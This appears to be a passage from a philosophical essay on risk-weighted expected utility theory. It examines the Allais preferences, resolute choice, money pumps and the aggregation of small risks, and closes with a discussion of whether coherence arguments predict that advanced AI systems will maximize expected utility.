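In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) apply the question to the Allais choices. A million dollars is a gamble over how one's life will go, and under REU theory an agent can't replace that gamble with a single number. They give the prizes of nothing, one million and five million dollars average utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and spread the possible results around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p², the "safe" million is then worth 0.887 and the gamble that most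 people turn down is worth 0.900. The agent takes the gamble, as an EU maximizer would, so the preferences that motivated the theory disappear. Those preferences return if the standard deviation is 0.1 and the agent is slightly more cautious, but the agent must then be almost certain that life with the million will be better than they would expect life without it to be.

Buchak replies, first, that a million dollars mainly makes the worst lives less likely, so the curves should be lopsided. With lopsided curves and a smaller gap in utility between one million and five, r(p) = p² gives the Allais preferences again, though Buchak concedes that such models are speculative. Second, Buchak replies that people considering the Allais choices are meant to take the prizes at face value, like the details of any thought experiment.

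The second reply protects the thought experiment, but it is less useful to someone facing a real decision who can't trace every consequence. Thoma and Weisberg argue that such a person should simplify the problem and then maximize EU, even if REU is the correct rule for the full problem. Under some plausible assumptions from Buchak's book, the two rules lead to nearly the same choices in the grand world, where EU gives the same answer as in the small world. Their argument depends heavily on those assumptions. If the yogurt were Rhoda's whole world, EU would value it at −7, while even her faulty shortcut gives −24.6, much closer to the correct −23.06.

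## What the argument shows about coherence arguments for expected utility

Rhoda's loss in Problem 2 seems to support a more ambitious argument, a coherence argument for expected utility. Its first premise is that any agent who doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. If rational agents avoid dominated strategies, then they maximize expected utility.

But Rhoda is a counterexample to that claim if she chooses resolutely. At the start of Problem 2, taking the news and then choosing L1 is worth 1001 to her, while declining the news and choosing L1 is worth 1000. Briggs points out in a footnote that REU theory ranks the dominating strategy higher at the first choice. The same is true in any other problem, because improving a strategy in every state raises its REU. So an agent who picks the strategy with the highest REU at the start, and carries it out, can't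 end up with a dominated one.

Resolute Rhoda can avoid dominated strategies without maximizing EU because her choices in each problem need only match those of an EU maximizer with some set of probabilities, which can differ between the problems. If ticket 1 were likelier to come up than tickets 2 to 11 put together, Eulalie would prefer L1 to L2, as Rhoda does. If it were less likely, Eulalie would prefer L4 to L3, again like Rhoda. No single set of probabilities would lead Eulalie to have both preferences.

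A coherence argument against Rhoda therefore needs a further premise about how agents choose over time. Briggs says an REU maximizer can escape the loss by choosing resolutely or by revising the risk function r in response to new information.

### Sticking to the plan

Resolute choice is demanding for Rhoda. If she learns that the ticket is numbered 1 to 11, she must choose L1 even though she now prefers L2. By her present valuation, she gives up 652.9 utils to follow a plan that was only 1 util better than declining the news.

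Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that no version of resolute choice rescues such an agent. If Rhoda simply acts against her preference, she is irrational, because her preferences already cover everything she cares about. She had a good reason to adopt the plan, but the alternative then was 1000, and now it is L2. If adopting the plan makes her want L1, she escapes only by giving up the preferences she was supposed to be defending. If the plan leaves her unable to choose L2, she has a way to bind herself that the original problem didn't include.

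Rhoda might also care about keeping to her plans, in which case L1 chosen as planned is better for her than L1 alone. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to value keeping to a plan for its own sake once the reasons for the plan have lapsed. As Gustafsson acknowledges, this reply is more contentious than the others because it limits what a rational agent may care about.

A better defence of resolute choice accepts that Rhoda acts against a preference but denies that this has to be irrational. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, suggests that resolute choice is compatible with taking the best means to one's ends if, as Buchak holds, only the utilities of outcomes express those ends. The news doesn't change how much Rhoda wants 2000 or 1000, but it does change her ranking of two gambles, which reflects how she pursues her aims as a whole. If "as a whole" covers everything from the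 first choice onwards, she has some reason to go on judging L1 and L2 as parts of the gamble she started with. But someone who takes the time-slice view of agents can't use this defence, because on that view the later Rhoda has no special tie to the earlier Rhoda's gamble.

Resolute choice also comes in degrees. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, treats it as cooperation between an agent's successive selves, who need not simply obey the first. In the least demanding version, each self only refuses steps that occur solely in dominated strategies. Declining the news in Problem 2 is such a step, because Rhoda could take the news, make the same later choice and get the bonus as well. She therefore takes the news and is then free to choose L2. This strategy isn't dominated, but it was worth only 991.1 to her at the start, when she could have had 1000 for certain.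 Jaffray also constructs a longer problem in which selves who cooperate only this much still end up with a dominated strategy.

### Revising the risk function

Rhoda might instead become more cautious when she hears 1–11. L1 then pays 1000 for certain and L2 pays 2000 with probability 10/11, so she sticks with L1 only if r(10/11), currently 0.826, drops below 0.5. Suppose she lowers it to 0.4 whenever she hears 1–11.

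That solves Problem 2, but it moves the problem to her choice between L3 and L4, the other Allais pair. On tickets 1 to 11, L3 pays the same as L1, and L4 pays the same as L2. Rhoda prefers L4 at the start, and will keep to it after the news only if r(10/11) is above 0.5. If it is 0.4, she would switch to L3. As a sophisticated chooser, she would foresee this and turn down any bonus below 7.9 utils for hearing the news, since L4 is worth 20 to her and L3 only 12.1.

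So the revision has to depend on what tickets 12 to 100 would have paid, although Rhoda now knows that none of them was drawn. The economist Mark Machina defended this kind of dependence in 1989. On his approach, an agent evaluates what is left of a gamble together with the risks already run, so Rhoda would keep comparing L1 and L2 as acts over all 100 tickets. The 10/11 chance of 2000 would then have a weight of 0.476 if the other tickets would have paid 1000, and 0.826 if they would have paid nothing.

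Rhoda is keeping her old r and applying it to the whole of the original gamble, so it would be misleading to call 0.476 a value of a new risk function. If the other tickets paid 1000, a 10/11 chance of 1000, and otherwise nothing, would get a weight of 0.904. Her approach is very close to choosing resolutely. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes Machina's solution as similar to the philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, though formally different.

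Machina's best-known example raises the question of whether risks that are over should still count. A mother has one treat and two children, and tosses a coin to decide who gets it. Once the coin has landed, she isn't indifferent about which child gets the treat, and she doesn't want to toss again. Gustafsson replies that giving a child the treat fairly is a different outcome from giving it unfairly, so the mother is responding to a difference in what happens now. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, accept that past chances can matter to fairness, but doubt that they can matter in the Allais case. Someone who wants to avoid risk can avoid it just as well after the news, whatever the other tickets would have paid.

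Bradley and Stefánsson would rather give up the assumption that a plan is worth the same as a single act with the same payoffs. In both Allais problems, their cautious agent plans to take the sure prize after the news, and does so. Rhoda instead wants L2 once she has heard 1–11, but she could use the same idea and value the news by what she expects to hold afterwards, which is worth 1653.9 on tickets 1 to 11 and 1001 on the rest. The news would then be worth 1008.9 to her, and she would accept it.

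She would also give up utility for useless news. Suppose she already holds L2 and can't exchange it. By this method L2 is worth 990.1 without the news and 1007.9 with it, so she would give up as much as 17.8 utils to hear something she can't act on. Unless she values early news for its own sake, she is still following a dominated strategy, though a different one.

### A money pump without news

The coin-toss example in which Rhoda pays to cancel two offers is a version of what Gustafsson calls the Constant-Outcomes Money Pump. The table compares her three plans. She starts with L3 if the coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. The fees are 2 utils for trading and 1 for cancelling.

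| Plan | Heads, tickets 1–11 | Heads, tickets 12–100 | Tails, tickets 1–11 | Tails, tickets 12–100 | Rhoda's value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 1000 | 0 | 0 or 2000 | 1000 | 305 |
| Pay to cancel the offers | 999 | −1 | −1 or 1999 | 999 | 304 |
| Trade after the toss | −2 or 1998 | −2 | 998 | 998 | 303 |

Rhoda foresees that she would trade whichever way the coin landed, so leaving the offers open amounts to choosing the bottom row. She therefore pays to cancel them, although refusing everything would have left her 1 util better off in every state.

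The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The agent reasons backwards, at least at points they can reach without an irrational choice.
- What it is rational to choose at some point depends only on what can still happen from there. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- A rational agent who knows the whole problem won't pay for something they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.
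- If an agent prefers one gamble to another, they will still prefer it after some small fee.
- A gamble becomes worse if its prizes shrink by a fee and their probabilities stay the same.
- The situation is possible, and if certain preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational everywhere.

Rhoda doesn't object to the two assumptions about fees, and Buchak accepts a stronger principle than the one about shrinking prizes. Resolute choosers reject decision-tree separability. Anyone who shares Buchak's narrow notion of availability can also deny that Rhoda could have kept her gamble for free, since she can't settle in advance that she will refuse both trades. Gustafsson answers a similar objection by saying that the agent's own preferences prevent this, and that the argument is against those preferences, not the first choice.

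The money pump uses only Rhoda's two original Allais preferences, while Problem 2 depends on what she would prefer after hearing 1–11. The money pump therefore also works against an agent who revises r on hearing about the tickets, unless a coin toss changes r as well.

The backward reasoning is also easier to defend here. No choices remain once Rhoda has paid, so we don't have to assume that she would stay rational after an irrational choice. Suppose it were rational to leave the offers open. Rhoda would then reach the trades without having made a mistake, so she would still expect herself to choose rationally, and she would trade. She would end up with a plan worth 303 when she could have had one worth 304, so leaving the offers open wasn't rational after all.

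Even so, ruling out the Allais preferences doesn't establish EU, which also requires complete, transitive and continuous preferences, as well as a stronger principle than the one this money pump supports. Gustafsson defends all of these, but for continuity he has only a near money pump, in which the agent pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of a benefit. An agent who first minimizes the chance of the worst outcome, and considers better outcomes only to break ties, violates continuity. They don't maximize EU, but nobody can lead them into a sure loss. So even without resolute choice, not every agent who departs from EU is liable to dominated strategies.

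### Many small risks

If resolute choice protects Rhoda, it may also make her behave much like Eulalie. Thoma begins with the economist Paul Samuelson's colleague, who turned down an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100 but would accept a hundred such bets. Rhoda would make the same choices if she valued every dollar equally. One bet is worth −25 dollars to her, two together −12.5, and three 9.4. A hundred are worth about 4,155, or nearly 42 each, compared with 50 each for Eulalie. (Thoma's figure for the hundred, 4,004.56, is too low.) Wins and losses partly cancel out over many independent bets, so Rhoda's caution reduces the value of each bet by less as the number of bets grows.

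Few people are offered a hundred bets at once, but everyone takes many small risks over a lifetime, such as catching an unreliable train or trying a new restaurant. A resolute agent makes one plan for the whole series. Thoma adds the common view that a decision in a small world should approximate the one the agent would make in the grand world, which here includes all their later choices. Together these assumptions lead a resolute REU maximizer to treat small risks almost exactly as an EU maximizer would. Thoma cites Briggs's point that parts of a gamble have no stable value, and adds the problem that an agent's choice can depend on how many bets she plans for. For example, Rhoda refuses the bet if she plans for two such bets but accepts it if she plans for three.

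Sophisticated Rhoda does worse. If she knows there will be exactly a hundred bets, and learns each result before the next bet, she will refuse the last one. She therefore treats the ninety-ninth as if it were the last and refuses it too, and so on back to the first. She would pay up to 4,155 dollars to bind herself to accept all the bets, although she could accept them for nothing.

REU theorists could let agents choose how far ahead to plan, or let them be resolute only some of the time. Thoma objects that the same r would then be compatible with both accepting every bet and refusing every bet, and would no longer represent a steady attitude to risk or give much guidance.

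This is a serious problem for REU as an account of everyday caution, but it has limits. The underlying theorem, from Buchak's book, covers repetitions of a single gamble, and Thoma describes the extension to a mixture of small risks as speculation. A choice that could decide the course of a life also doesn't average out in this way, so Rhoda may keep her Allais preferences when the prizes are large enough.

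That is compatible with Briggs's suggestion, at the end of a review of Buchak's book, that REU might supplement EU instead of competing with it, because different levels of idealization may be useful in different circumstances. Buchak doesn't endorse this. One could develop it by using EU for small, repeated risks and REU for rare, large ones. An agent who did this would lose much less through excessive caution, but would still have Rhoda's preferences in the large cases and so could still pay to avoid news.

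### Predictions about AI systems

Some writers on AI safety use coherence arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the idea to Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky and reconstructs it roughly as follows. Unless an agent maximizes EU, someone can offer it a series of trades that guarantees it a loss. Developers will work hard to make advanced systems competent, and competent systems won't accept such trades. Advanced systems will therefore behave as if they maximize EU.

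Thornley, whose 2023 work Bales cites, denies that any theorem establishes the first step. The theorems that people usually cite show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing EU, but not that an agent who breaks the axioms will choose a dominated strategy. Money pumps are meant to show this, but Thornley doubts that they work for completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Like resolute choice, this rule makes past options matter, but the agent never has to act against a preference to follow it.

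Bales is more willing to accept the money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence (the counterpart of the STP for gambles with known probabilities), but not for continuity. Bales mainly doubts that advanced systems will avoid every possible loss of this kind. Company boards face strong pressure to decide well, yet many use majority voting, which can produce cyclic preferences. A weakness matters only if someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and can offer the right trades. Removing every such weakness would also take effort that developers could spend on other abilities, and maximizing EU exactly over a detailed description of the world requires too much computation.

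Bales therefore suggests a weaker prediction, that pressure to avoid losses will push systems closer to maximizing EU, especially in situations they are likely to face and in which others could exploit them. Rhoda's case raises a difficulty for this prediction too. Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice concern whether it is rational, and don't show that nobody could build or train a system that chooses this way. A system that reliably carried out the plan with the highest REU would also avoid dominated strategies, so pressure to avoid them doesn't by itself favour EU over REU.
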